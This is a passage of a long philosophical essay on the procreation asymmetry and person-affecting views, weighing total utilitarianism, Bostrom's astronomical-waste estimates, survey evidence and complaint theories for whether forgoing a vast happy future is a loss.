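# The procreation asymmetry, person-affecting views and the value of happy futures that never come about

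## The Asymmetry and the size of what might be forgone

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go. One of its central ideas is the procreation asymmetry, usually called "the Asymmetry", which holds that we ought not to create people with bad lives but are not required to create people with good ones. If a couple know that any child of theirs would live in constant pain, they have a strong moral reason not to conceive. If they know instead that their child would flourish, they may have the child or not, and few people would accuse them of failing in a duty if they stayed childless.

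Philosophers often call these two kinds of life "miserable" and "happy" as shorthand. A happy life is good overall for the person who lives it, and a miserable life is bad overall, whatever turns out to make a life good (pleasure, satisfied desires, friendship, achievement). Numbers attached to lives stand for lifetime welfare, which is above zero for happy lives and below zero for miserable ones.

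The Asymmetry sounds modest when applied to a single couple, but much less so when applied to a choice made by humanity as a whole. Suppose people decide never to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and so never settle the stars with its help. Enormous numbers of happy people might then never exist. A forgone future is one like this, full of good lives but closed off by a choice. If nobody has to create one happy child, perhaps nobody has to create a trillion either, and humanity loses little by letting such a future go. That is a large conclusion to rest on an intuition about childless couples, so it matters exactly what the intuition is.

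### Narveson's argument and McMahan's name for it

The modern discussion began as a defence of utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by their effects on happiness. A common objection was that utilitarians must want as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeds their misery. Jan Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, thought that this misread the theory. The classical utilitarians wanted everyone to be as happy as possible, which he took to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, and this does not require creating more people.

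Narveson illustrated the mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia. Its king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian becomes happier. The king's subjects would be right to feel cheated, since "Fervians" meant one group in the promise and a larger group in the result. Having a happy child works the same way. Adding a child with a happiness of 2 to nine people who average 1 raises the average to 1.1, but none of the nine gains anything. Narveson thought it made no sense to ask whether the child gains, because there is no earlier or alternative condition of the child to compare its happiness with.

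Narveson's argument concerns only what he called direct effects, meaning the happiness of the new person. He allowed that benefits to other people, such as peace in the world or support for an ageing population, can be reasons for having a child.

He argued that misery is different, because a couple who knowingly have a miserable child cause suffering that they had a duty to prevent. A couple without children cannot fail to make their children happy, since they have none. So direct effects can create a duty not to have children, but never a duty to have them. Philosophers still dispute whether this reasoning treats happiness and misery even-handedly, and later theories try to justify the result better by appealing to complaints, conditional reasons or the harm of existence itself.

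In *Moral problems of population*, Narveson (1973) gave the half of the view about happy people its best-known wording: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Elliott Thornley writes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that existing person-affecting views all imply something close to this slogan. On such views, what matters is how acts affect particular people, so creating happy people is permitted but not required.

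Jeff McMahan (1981) named the Asymmetry in *Problems of Population Theory*, a review of a collection of essays on future generations. He wrote that if a person's life would be worse than no life at all, that is a strong moral reason against bringing the person into existence, but if the life would be worth living, that provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" in favour. He remarked that Narveson accepts this pair of claims and that it fits common sense.

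The words in McMahan's parenthesis hardly matter for a single child, but they matter a great deal when the numbers are very large. Someone who gives each forgone happy life a millionth of the weight of an existing person's life must still count a trillion forgone lives as equal to a million existing ones, while someone who gives them no weight can ignore their number. Decades later, McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, argued for the version with a weak reason. He also distinguished the Asymmetry from a further belief that people tend to confuse with it, that creating a happy person is permissible. An antinatalist, who thinks it wrong to have children, can accept both halves of the Asymmetry and reject this further belief.

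### Better outcomes and required acts

So far this report has treated the Asymmetry as a deontic claim, meaning a claim about which acts are permitted or required. It can also be stated as an axiological claim, about which outcomes are better or worse. Johann Frick's *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014) sets out both forms, calling the first "normative" and the second "evaluative".

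McMahan's version is deontic. It applies to someone making a decision, such as the couple who could have a flourishing child. On this view, the child's future happiness gives them no reason, or only a weak one, to have the child.

The philosopher Nils Holtug stated the axiological version of the Asymmetry: adding people whose lives are bad overall makes an outcome worse, while adding people whose lives are good overall does not make it better. This version compares outcomes whether or not anyone is choosing between them. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson quotes, asked his readers to compare a universe containing one million happy beings with a universe containing two million who are just as happy. Smart could not help preferring the larger universe. On the axiological Asymmetry, it is no better than the smaller one, although it would be worse if the second million were miserable.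 Narveson replied that the size of a population is a matter of taste.

A person can accept the deontic form of the Asymmetry and reject the axiological one. Many people think that giving a kidney to a stranger makes things go better but is not obligatory. Someone could likewise think that having a happy child makes the world better but that parents are free not to. On this view, humanity would do nothing wrong by forgoing a happy future, but the loss would still be immense. To conclude that *nothing was lost*, one needs the axiological form, or an argument that derives it from the deontic one. Frick attempts such an argument, holding that the axiological Asymmetry is true because the deontic one is.

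### What total utilitarianism counts as lost

The clearest rival to the Asymmetry is total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, and the right act is the one that leads to the best available outcome. *Population Ethics* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2023) expresses the value of a population as N × Q, the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred at level 5 both come to 1,000, so the two populations are equally good. Extra welfare adds the same amount to the sum whether it goes to existing people or comes from adding new ones. Raising an existing person from 1 to 100 adds 99 units, and creating a new person at 100 adds 100, so creating the new person is better on the total view.

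Many people recoil at that, and the theory has a more notorious consequence, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of one trillion. Two trillion people at level 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so the theory ranks their world as better. Much of the Asymmetry's appeal is that it might avoid results like these, because lives that add no value cannot outweigh a fall in everyone else's welfare.

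Total utilitarianism also puts a price on delay. Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives go unlived for as long as humanity fails to settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. He started from three figures:

- The supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros).
- A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
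- A human brain performs about 10^17 operations per second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two gives 10^55 operations per second for the whole supercluster. Dividing that by the third gives 10^38 human minds running at once, with the surroundings they experience adding little to the computation required. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means forgoing about 10^38 lives, which Bostrom also expresses as about 10^29 lives per second.

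Some readers will doubt that a mind running on a computer could be a person, so he made a second calculation with biological humans only. If an average star could support 10^10 people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 at a time. If each person lives for a century, or about three billion seconds, every second of delay loses more than 10^13 (ten trillion) lives.

These estimates of capacity assume technology that nobody has, and Bostrom attached no importance to the exact values. The two results differ by a factor of 10^15 but support the same conclusion for a total utilitarian. His assumption that the lives would be worth living deserves more suspicion. He reasoned that a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide the minimum that a good life needs. If even a small share of the lives were miserable, a total utilitarian would subtract their misery from an enormous sum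 of happiness, but a defender of the Asymmetry may not count that happiness as offsetting the misery.

On this accounting, never settling space is much worse than settling it late. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. Bostrom therefore judged that a delay of more than ten million years would be worth accepting to cut existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth is wiped out or its prospects permanently crippled, by one percentage point. He advised total utilitarians to put safety ahead of speed, but added that the advice changes if only existing people count.

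More cautious estimates are still vast. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) puts the expected number of future lives at around 10^30, or around 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about the spread of humanity through space. Thornley describes a future in which nobody leaves Earth and ten billion people live per century for a billion years, which gives 10^17 lives.

Thornley uses that last figure to show how total utilitarianism bears on an ordinary decision. Suppose that $4,500 given to a malaria charity would save a child, who would live another 70 good years. The same money given to an organisation that works on nuclear risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10^-16). If survival would lead to 10^17 lives of 70 good years each, the second donation yields an expected 700 years of good life, ten times as much as the first.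 Most people will want to resist the conclusion that the second donation is better. Thornley thinks the most natural way to do so is to point out that the child already exists, while nearly all the people who would live those 700 years do not and need never exist.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

That reply relies on a distinction between necessary people, who exist under every option, and contingent people, who exist under only some. In the choice between the two donations, the child with malaria is necessary and the inhabitants of the distant future are contingent. The Asymmetry cannot be explained simply by saying that contingent people do not count, because a miserable child whom a couple might conceive is also contingent, and under the first half of the Asymmetry, it is wrong for the couple to create that child.

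Happy contingent people also pose a problem for person-affecting views. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit (2017) imagines a woman, Clare, who is deciding when to conceive. If she conceives now, her child will have a disease that has no early effects but kills at forty. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, who will be healthy and live to eighty.

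| | Clare conceives now | Clare waits two months | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare | exists | exists | necessary |
| First child | lives to 40 | never exists | contingent |
| Second child | never exists | lives to 80 | contingent |

Most people think Clare ought to wait, yet it is hard to find anyone for whom conceiving now would be worse. The child she would have now has a life well worth living and could not have had a longer one, because if Clare had waited, this child would never have existed. The child she would have had later never exists, and so loses nothing. Parfit contrasts Clare with Ruth, who is already pregnant and can take a painless treatment that would let her child live to eighty instead of forty. If Ruth refuses, a particular person lives half as long as they could have.

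This is the non-identity problem. Acts that shape the future also change who will exist, so a poor future may be worse for nobody in it. The problem conflicts with the person-affecting restriction, the principle that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. By that principle, the outcome is no better if Clare waits.

What happens in Clare's case also happens all the time on a large scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a split-second delay before conception would very probably have led to a different child. Any large policy alters when people meet and conceive, and the differences spread. McMahan observed in 1981 that after several generations there is likely to be no one alive who would have existed under another policy. Parfit's example is a community that chooses a cheap source of energy over a cleaner one.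 Centuries later, the extra warming brings floods and droughts that kill many people. None of the victims would have existed if the community had chosen differently, but Parfit still thought the choice plainly wrong.

The Asymmetry is therefore awkward to defend. Forgoing a happy child seems harmless because nobody is there to miss out, but the same reasoning appears to excuse Clare and the polluting community. A decision about superintelligence or the settlement of space would change who is born at least as thoroughly as an energy policy, so beyond the first few generations, practically everyone it affects would exist only because of it.

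Another of Parfit's cases removes nearly every other consideration. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Nobody is killed or made miserable, and everyone gets what they chose. Parfit believed that this would probably be very much worse than a history that continued, given what later generations could achieve over the next million or billion years. Narveson ended his 1967 paper by asking whether a universe with people in it is morally better than one without, and answered that, as such, it is not. If he was right, and the happy lives in a forgone future carry no weight, what considerations remain when humanity decides whether to bring that future about? And can anyone hold that view without having to accept something harder to believe than Bostrom's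 arithmetic?

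## How strong the intuition is: surveys, explanations and a weaker version

Some philosophers who defend the Asymmetry treat it as obvious that a child's future happiness is no reason to have the child, and then look for a theory that fits. Jonas Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, notes that they do not even aim to derive the Asymmetry from independent premises. Their defences are therefore weakened if most people turn out not to share the intuition, or if those who do are really thinking about something else, such as how hard it is to raise a child.

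### What survey participants thought

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated how its value would change if one more person joined, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The new person would be at either +100 (the best bliss imaginable) or −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) on a happiness scale. The axiological Asymmetry implies a rating of 4 for adding the happy person, but the average was 5.06. Adding the unhappy person averaged 3.08, about as far below 4 as the happy person's rating was above it.

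Another experiment, with 369 participants, varied the world to which a person was added. When the world was empty, participants rated adding a happy person 5.64 on average and adding an unhappy person 2.38. When it already held ten billion neutral people, the average ratings were 4.74 and 3.14.

The evidence for symmetry in these results is weaker than the evidence against neutrality. Caviola and colleagues found no significant difference in strength between the two judgments, but with samples this small they might have missed one. Averages can also hide disagreement, since a few people who hold the strict Asymmetry could cancel out others who care more about adding happiness than about avoiding misery. David Reinstein reports similar worries in his summary of two public evaluations of the study, which The Unjournal commissioned from experts. Still, if nearly everyone thought that happy additions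 were neutral, the averages would have stayed close to 4.

Participants weighed happiness and unhappiness less evenly when they judged whole populations. Caviola and colleagues asked what share of a world's thousand people would have to be extremely happy, with the rest extremely unhappy, for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was about 76 per cent, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. The researchers gave torture as the example of unhappiness and falling in love as the example of happiness, so some participants may have thought the unhappiness more intense. When the researchers told 278 other people that both were mild and equally intense, the average fell to 62 per cent, and 37 per cent of these participants answered 50 or 51.

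Probably no one was weighing happiness against misery very precisely. One experiment varied how intense each was. If "mild" means a level of 1 on the scale, "extreme" means 100, and happiness and misery count equally, then mildly happy people must make up more than 99 per cent of a world to outweigh extremely unhappy ones. Participants asked for 82 per cent. With extreme happiness and mild unhappiness, about 1 per cent would be enough, but participants asked for 62. By classical utilitarian standards, they gave misery far too little weight in the first case and far too much in the second.

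The number of people also affected participants' preferences. Caviola and colleagues described pairs of civilisations to 789 participants. Both civilisations in a pair would last for millions of years with ample room and resources, and they differed only in population. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

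| Everyone's life is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

As the populations grew, the aversion to more unhappy people strengthened, while the preference for more happy people weakened and had reversed by the choice between one billion and ten billion. In *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the Center for Reducing Suffering infers that people on average care more about preventing a very large miserable population than about creating a very large happy one, and that the gap may widen further at the scale of space settlement.

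The answers about neutral lives are a reason for caution. Participants liked larger populations less even when nobody in them was happy or unhappy, perhaps because they couldn't help thinking about crowding. Subtracting the neutral scores gives a rough correction. The preference for more happy people then falls from 0.47 points to 0.23 as the populations grow. The aversion to more unhappy people, which grew with population size before the correction, now falls too, from 1.61 to 1.16. It is still stronger than the preference for more happy people at every size.

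### The 100-to-1 ratio and how easily it moves

The same researchers found a much more lopsided ratio in a pilot study of 172 people. Participants imagined a button that would create a new world containing 10 people who generally suffer and X people who are generally happy, and said how high X would have to be for them to push it. The median ratio was 100 to 1, or 1,000 happy people for the 10 who suffer, according to Magnus Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022). Vinding complained that William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* cited the symmetrical result about adding one person and left out the findings that point the other way.

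In a reply to Vinding, David Althaus, who co-wrote the survey, warned against relying on any single number. In another pilot, participants rated the creation of one person by what Althaus calls a magical machine. Creating a happy person scored 4.4 out of 7, barely better than neutral, and creating an unhappy person scored 1.4, close to the bottom of the scale. Anyone who saw only that pilot would think the Asymmetry very popular. The median answer to the ratio question was 3 to 4 with the standard wording, but 8.5 when the question was reworded in terms of a multiplier.

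The button questions also differ from the main experiments in being about an act. Caviola and colleagues say that in preliminary studies people required more happiness to push a button creating a population than to call the same population good overall. Perhaps participants think adding happy people makes the world better but is not required, and are wary of causing suffering themselves. If so, the 100-to-1 ratio is evidence for a deontic asymmetry, but not much evidence about whether happy lives have value.

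Even the milder ratios may come from the question's phrasing. Stijn Bruers, one of The Unjournal's reviewers, suggested asking the question in reverse. Someone who wants 75 per cent of people to be happy before calling a world positive might also want 75 per cent to be unhappy before calling it negative. That person weighs happiness and misery equally but wants a large majority before making either judgment. Caviola and colleagues did not ask the reverse question, and Reinstein searched for follow-up studies and found none.

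In an earlier survey, published in 2020, the economist Dean Spears asked participants to consider the choice from the parents' point of view. They read about a couple with two children who could not decide whether to have a third, then sorted possible facts about the child into reasons for, reasons against and irrelevant facts. Nearly three-quarters counted an especially happy life as a reason for having the child and an especially unhappy life as a reason against. Only 12.5 per cent in one round and 15.1 per cent in another gave the answers that fit the strict Asymmetry.

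Aaron doubts that these answers were about the child's happiness alone. A happy child also brings joy to parents and siblings. Knowing that a child will be happy removes worries, such as those about illness, so it might sway an undecided couple without itself being a reason to have the child. Or happiness may be what he calls a dampener, which weakens the reasons against creating a person but does not count in favour of it. He adds that when Spears asked participants about lives graded from 0 to 10, at most about 47 per cent saw even the best life as counting in favour of having the child.

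In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) asked whether something that takes so much philosophical sophistication to isolate can be a pre-theoretical intuition. He also pointed out that participants who solved simple but tricky arithmetic problems were more likely to reject the Asymmetry. His question is fair, but it applies equally to the intuition behind the symmetrical view, since support for that view also varies with the wording. Judging by both surveys, the strict Asymmetry is a poor description of what ordinary people think about outcomes, and a milder tendency to give misery more weight is a better one.

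### Burdens, partiality and an apple

Even if many people see value in an extra happy life, it seems clear that a couple may stay childless. Richard Yetter Chappell's explanation, in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2016), is that philosophers have confused what is good with what morality can demand.

Having a child is very demanding. Chappell suggests that pregnancy alone is more demanding than donating a kidney, and parents then face years of raising the child or the pain of giving the child up. Even people who would enjoy parenthood have a right to make such a personal decision for themselves. By contrast, the duty not to have a miserable child hardly burdens anyone, because no decent person wants to have one. This difference in burdens is enough to explain why people have a duty not to have a miserable child but no duty to have a happy one, so happy lives can still be as valuable as they seem.

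If Chappell is right, the intuition should disappear when creating people burdens nobody. In his test case, A Distant Realm, a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in a place you can never reach, unless you pluck and eat a particular apple. Chappell finds it clear that you have good reason to leave the apple alone, and plausible that eating it would be wrong. He made this a case of *not preventing* happy lives because avoiding the creation of a miserable child only requires holding back, so the fair comparison is with another duty to hold back.

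The survey evidence on costless creation is mixed. In the main experiments by Caviola and colleagues, nobody had to bear or raise the newcomer, and participants thought the world better for having one more happy person, as Chappell would predict. But people asked about the magical machine, which also spares everyone the burdens of parenthood, saw hardly any good in creating a happy person. Chappell's account of burdens cannot explain their answers, and it would not persuade Narveson. Nor does it explain away the intuition of a reader who feels free to eat the apple, and Chappell allows that some philosophers will feel this way.

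Chappell also considers an argument from partiality. Ann's welfare is barely above zero. You can either raise it greatly or create a new person, Ben, whose welfare would equal Ann's gain. Nearly everyone would help Ann, and the philosopher Melinda Roberts took this as support for the view that Ben's missing happiness has no moral significance. Chappell thinks the preference may have other explanations. We may favour Ann because she is badly off, and he finds the choice less clear if she is already doing very well. Or we may give extra weight to people who exist whatever we decide, much as we favour our friends. In either case Ben's happiness still counts for something, and a large enough amount would outweigh a trivial benefit to Ann.

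Partiality to existing people could justify too much, because it would also discount the misery of possible people. Suppose you spare Ann a minor harm and thereby let a miserable man, Moe, come into existence. Moe is now as real as Ann, so you no longer have grounds for discounting his suffering, and you could have foreseen that you would regret your choice. Chappell therefore proposes discounting a possible person's interest in existing but never their interest in *not* existing. We would then have some reason to create good lives and more reason to prevent bad ones.

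### Extinction and the values it brings in

Critics of the Asymmetry sometimes test it by applying it to human extinction. Nils Holtug imagined that the last few people on Earth can either repopulate the world or let humanity end. They would be equally happy either way. Of the billions of people who would follow, perhaps one in 100,000 would be miserable and the rest happy. Under the axiological Asymmetry, only the misery counts, so extinction is the better outcome, which Holtug found hard to accept.

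In *The 'Asymmetry' and extinction thought experiments* (2015), Simon Knutsson develops an objection that the philosopher Christopher Meacham had made earlier. Holtug wanted to compare outcomes that differ only in welfare, but a reader who pictures an empty Earth also pictures the end of a species, its cultures and everything it has learned. That reader can think extinction is terrible because of those losses and still believe that extra happy lives add no value.

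Meacham's alternative case does not involve extinction. A deity chooses between two worlds, both full of well-off beings who will go on reproducing indefinitely. One world also contains an extra pair, one as happy as you like and the other with a life just barely not worth living. Meacham's own theory implies that the deity should leave the pair out, and in this case he no longer found that implication wrong. Knutsson notes that one could replace the pair with 100,000 happy people and one miserable person.

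Knutsson also offers a case in which humanity dies out after ten generations whatever happens. The population stays at about 100 in one outcome and 200 in the other, everyone has a good life, and the larger population produces no extra art or knowledge. The question is whether the outcome with 200 people is better. Nobody is miserable in either outcome, so the case tests neutrality by itself. Participants in the survey faced a similar choice between 1,000 and 10,000 happy people and leaned towards the larger number. They also leaned that way when the lives were neutral, but less strongly.

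Knutsson is right that Holtug's example cannot show on its own that happy lives have value. But the other values he lists do not require a large population. Ten billion people on one planet could preserve the species, its languages and its knowledge about as well as a civilisation spread over a supercluster. A defender of the Asymmetry can therefore deeply regret extinction but see little to regret if humanity survives and never leaves Earth.

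### McMahan's weaker asymmetry and very large numbers

McMahan gives up the claim that happy lives provide no reason at all. His alternative depends on whether a benefit is "comparative". Curing someone's illness is a comparative benefit, because the person would otherwise have been worse off. The good things in the life of a person we create are noncomparative benefits. They are good for that person, but McMahan denies that they are better for the person than never existing, since there would have been nobody to be worse off. Harms divide in the same way. For goods and harms of equal size, he ranks our reasons from strongest to weakest:

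1. not to harm someone who exists anyway
2. not to create someone whose life contains the harm
3. to benefit someone who exists anyway
4. to create someone whose life contains the benefit

He thinks that whether a person would otherwise have existed matters little, if at all, when we harm them, but much more when we benefit them. This is because withholding a benefit from an existing person leaves somebody worse off, and failing to create a happy person does not. So there is a reason to create happy people, but it ranks last. It is stronger the more good the life would contain, so Clare has more reason to have the child who would live to eighty than the one who would die at forty.

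McMahan admits that his view has awkward consequences. Most people feel that Clare's reason to choose the healthier child is stronger than any reason to have a child at all. On his view it should be weaker, because forty extra good years are a smaller good than a whole life of eighty.

The view may also imply a version of what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose that harms within a created life count three times as much as benefits. A life with 30 units of good and 20 of bad is worth living, but it scores 30 − 60 = −30. Three such lives score −90. A life with 20 units of bad and no good scores −60, so we would have more reason not to create the three happy people than not to create the one miserable person. McMahan thinks he can resist this conclusion. He could do so by weighing each life only after adding up its good and bad, so that a life worth living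 always counts in favour of creating it.

He does not say how much weaker the reason to create happy people is. If, for illustration, a created happy life has a hundredth of the weight it would have on the total view, Bostrom's 10^38 lives per century count for as much as 10^36. If it has a billionth, they count for as much as 10^29. We would have to divide by 10^28 to bring the total down to the weight of ten billion existing lives. No moderate discount comes close to that, and only a weight of zero removes the loss entirely.

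This arithmetic assumes that every happy life has the same weight. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has argued that extra happy lives add less and less value as a population grows. If the value each life adds shrinks fast enough, the total never rises above a ceiling. Parfit considered a similar idea but rejected it because of its implications. With such a ceiling, a forgone future would still be a loss, but not an astronomical one.

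With constant weights, a small discount on happiness can still change the verdict if some of the lives are miserable. The next table gives rounded totals for 10^38 lives, assuming that a miserable life is as bad as a happy life is good and that misery is not discounted.

| Share of lives that are miserable | Happy lives have full weight | Happy lives have 1/100 weight | Happy lives have no weight |
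|---|---|---|---|
| none | +10^38 | +10^36 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | +10^38 | +10^36 | −10^33 |
| 1 in 50 | +10^38 | −10^36 | −2 × 10^36 |

If a happy life has a hundredth of the weight of a miserable one, the total value turns negative once more than 1 life in 101 is miserable. If a miserable life has only three times the weight of a happy one, the total stays positive until a quarter of lives are miserable. These thresholds are the same for any population size, which affects only how good or bad the total is. A future with a vast population, 5 per cent of it miserable, would therefore be enormously good at a ratio of 3 to 1 and enormously bad at 100 to 1. Caviola and colleagues obtained both ratios from ordinary Americans by changing the question.

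## Nobody to complain: person-affecting and complaint-based theories

A forgone future is no loss at all only if the happy lives in it have no weight. Surveys cannot settle whether that is so, but there is a classic argument for it that needs just two premises. Thornley, who rejects the conclusion, sets the argument out in a post signed EJT (2024), *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*:

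- One outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person. This is the person-affecting restriction.
- Existing cannot be better or worse for a person than never existing. Thornley's name for this is existence anticomparativism.

Each premise is attractive on its own. It is odd to call an outcome better if it is better for nobody. If existing were better for Eve than never existing, never existing would presumably be worse for her. But someone who never exists cannot be badly off.

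Now suppose we could create Eve with a life at +10 without affecting anyone else. By the second premise, existing is not better for Eve. Her existence is not better for anyone else either, because it doesn't affect them. So, by the person-affecting restriction, the outcome with Eve is not better than the outcome without her. The same argument applies to every person in Bostrom's supercluster, so an empty supercluster is no worse than a full one.

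But the argument works equally well if Eve's life would be at −10. Never existing is not better for Eve, by the second premise, and her absence is not better for anyone else, so a world without her misery is no better than a world with it. If the premises imply that forgoing 10^38 happy lives is no loss, they also imply that creating 10^38 people in torment is no worse than not creating them. McMahan found this gap in Narveson's theory in 1981. If conceiving a child never affects the child for better or worse, the theory can explain why we need not create happy people but not why we must avoid creating miserable ones.

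A defender could weaken the second premise, so that existing can be worse for a person than never existing but still cannot be better. Thornley objects that the defender must then explain why the comparison works in only one direction, which is very nearly what needed explaining. Letting it work in both directions does not help, because creating Eve at +10 would then be better for Eve. McMahan shows where this second option leads. If conceiving people benefits them by the whole of their lifetime welfare, and an act is worse for people whenever another act would have been better for people, then the person-affecting view gives the same verdicts as total utilitarianism. So the defender needs a further premise that separates misery from happiness.

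### Whose welfare counts

Several attempts to supply that premise use a rule about whose welfare counts. Presentism counts only people who already exist when we choose. Necessitarianism counts only necessary people, who will exist whatever we choose. Actualism counts people who have existed, do exist or will exist, but not merely possible people, as *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* explains.

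Variabilism, which Melinda Roberts defended in 2011, classifies losses, rather than people, as morally significant or not. You suffer a loss if you have less welfare than you could have had, with non-existence treated as zero. The loss matters morally if and only if you exist in the outcome where you suffer it.

The table shows what each view, as well as an account by the philosopher Ralf Bader, permits in Eve's case. The results for the two premises alone rely on the assumption that we may choose any option unless another is better.

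| View | Eve at +10, or nobody | Eve at −10, or nobody | Eve at +10, Eve at −10, or nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two premises alone | either | either | +10 or nobody |
| Presentism | either | either | any of the three |
| Necessitarianism | either | either | any of the three |
| Actualism (if we choose the option) | either | nobody | +10 or nobody |
| Variabilism | either | nobody | +10 or nobody |
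| Bader's account | either | nobody | +10 or nobody |

Presentism permits Eve's misery because she does not exist yet, and necessitarianism permits it because she need never exist. They differ if Eve will be born whatever we do and we can only decide how well her life goes. Necessitarianism then requires us to choose +10, while presentism still gives us no reason to prefer it. This advantage shrinks the further ahead we look, since hardly anyone alive in three centuries will be someone who would have existed whatever we do today. A necessitarian would have to approve of a policy that left all of them in agony if it made existing people slightly better off.

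Actualism seems to do better. If we create Eve at −10, she is an actual person and we have done badly by her. If we create nobody, no actual person misses out. But once we have decided not to create her, she is merely possible, so actualism implies that it *would have been* permissible to create her at −10. Surely the wrongness of creating a miserable child does not depend on whether anyone does it. Tim Campbell and Patrick Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, describe a further difficulty that other philosophers had noticed. If you must create either Adam at −5 or Eve at −100, whichever option you choose turns out to be wrong, and the one you rejected would have been permissible.

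Variabilism gives the answers that defenders of the Asymmetry want, but it can no longer rely on the classic derivation. To say that Eve suffers a loss by existing at −10 rather than not at all, Roberts has to compare Eve's existence with her non-existence. The same comparison implies that Eve loses 10 units if we could have created her at +10 and did not. Roberts replies that this loss has no moral significance because Eve does not exist in that outcome. That may be right, but someone who doubts the Asymmetry will doubt this reply too.

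### Bader's ever-shorter lives

Bader, in *The asymmetry* (2022), keeps the idea that existence and non-existence are not comparable. He argues that "better for Eve" is a relation between two lives that Eve might live, and if she never exists, one of the two is missing. He also holds that what is better overall must consist in what is better for people. It follows that an outcome with Eve is neither better nor worse than one without her, nor equally good, however happy or miserable she would be. On his view, a constraint on action rules out creating her at −10.

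Suppose Eve's life would last eighty years and get steadily worse, with a total of −10. If it ended at forty, the total might be −5, and if it ended at twenty, −2.5. We can compare these lives because Eve exists in each of them, and the shorter the life, the better. As we keep halving the life, we approach no life. An agent who could cut the life short, and was committed to doing so whenever that made it better, could never let it begin. Bader concludes that we should not start something if we ought to prevent all its effects.

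The argument does not work in reverse for a happy life. Shortening such a life makes it worse and extending it makes it longer, but neither process gives a reason to create a life where there was none.

This is an ingenious way to get an asymmetry in reasons out of a symmetrical theory of value, but it depends on two unusual assumptions, and it is odd for the case against creating a tortured child to depend on them. The first is that every good and bad thing in a life shrinks to nothing as the life gets shorter. The second is that lives have no first instant, since otherwise the shortenings would leave a life consisting of a single moment. Bader thinks the argument could survive without the second assumption if misery always takes some time.

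Lives that start well and then go very badly are harder to handle, because cutting them short early removes happiness as well as misery. Bader offers two approaches. The first compares each shortened life only with the whole life, which rules out creating anyone whose life would be miserable overall. The second requires only that we not let a life continue past the point where it stops being worth living, and it drops the claim that overall misery is always a reason against creating someone.

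Even with the first repair, Bader's view implies that creating a supercluster full of tormented people would be wrong, but that the outcome would not be worse than an empty supercluster.

### Complaints and gratitude

In complaint theories, whether an act is wrong depends on whether anyone could object to it, not on a comparison of outcomes. Someone with a miserable life can object to having been created, but if we decline to create a happy person, nobody exists to object. Parfit (1987) connected this thought with T. M. Scanlon's theory that morality is about being able to justify our actions to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. On such a theory, one might say, an act can be wrong only if someone has a complaint about it that we cannot answer.

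Narveson wrote that duties must always be duties *to* someone, but McMahan noticed that this rules out the duty not to have a miserable child, because if the parents obey it, there is no child to whom they owed it. Narveson needed to claim instead that whenever we break a duty, we wrong someone. Jonathan Bennett proposed a rule with a similar effect, on which only the welfare of people who would exist if we did *not* perform an act can make the act obligatory. If we do not have a happy child, that child never exists, so its happiness cannot oblige us to have it, whereas a miserable child does exist if we fail to avoid having it, so its misery can oblige us to avoid having it.

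Timothy Sprigge replied to Narveson that a happy child would have reason to be grateful. The miserable child's complaint and the happy child's gratitude both exist only if we create the child, so if we must take account of the complaint in advance, it seems arbitrary to ignore the gratitude. McMahan adds that people really are glad or sorry to have been conceived, which suggests that they can make sense of comparing their lives with never existing. He found it paradoxical that once a happy person exists, they can say that not being conceived would have been worse for them, but if we do not conceive them, there is nobody for whom it is worse.

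If you give me a large sum of money, I owe you thanks, but I could not have complained if you had kept it. Gratitude can be fitting even when the giver had no duty to give, so a complaint theorist can accept Sprigge's point and still hold that people may choose not to have children. The point is more awkward for someone who thinks nothing is lost when a happy person never exists, because gratitude makes sense only if something good has happened to the person who feels it. Forgoing a future might wrong nobody even though the people in it would have had an enormous amount to be thankful for.

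### What a third option does

So far, complaint theories look like a promising defence of the deontic Asymmetry. But they face a serious problem when there are more than two options, because happy people can then complain that they could have been happier.

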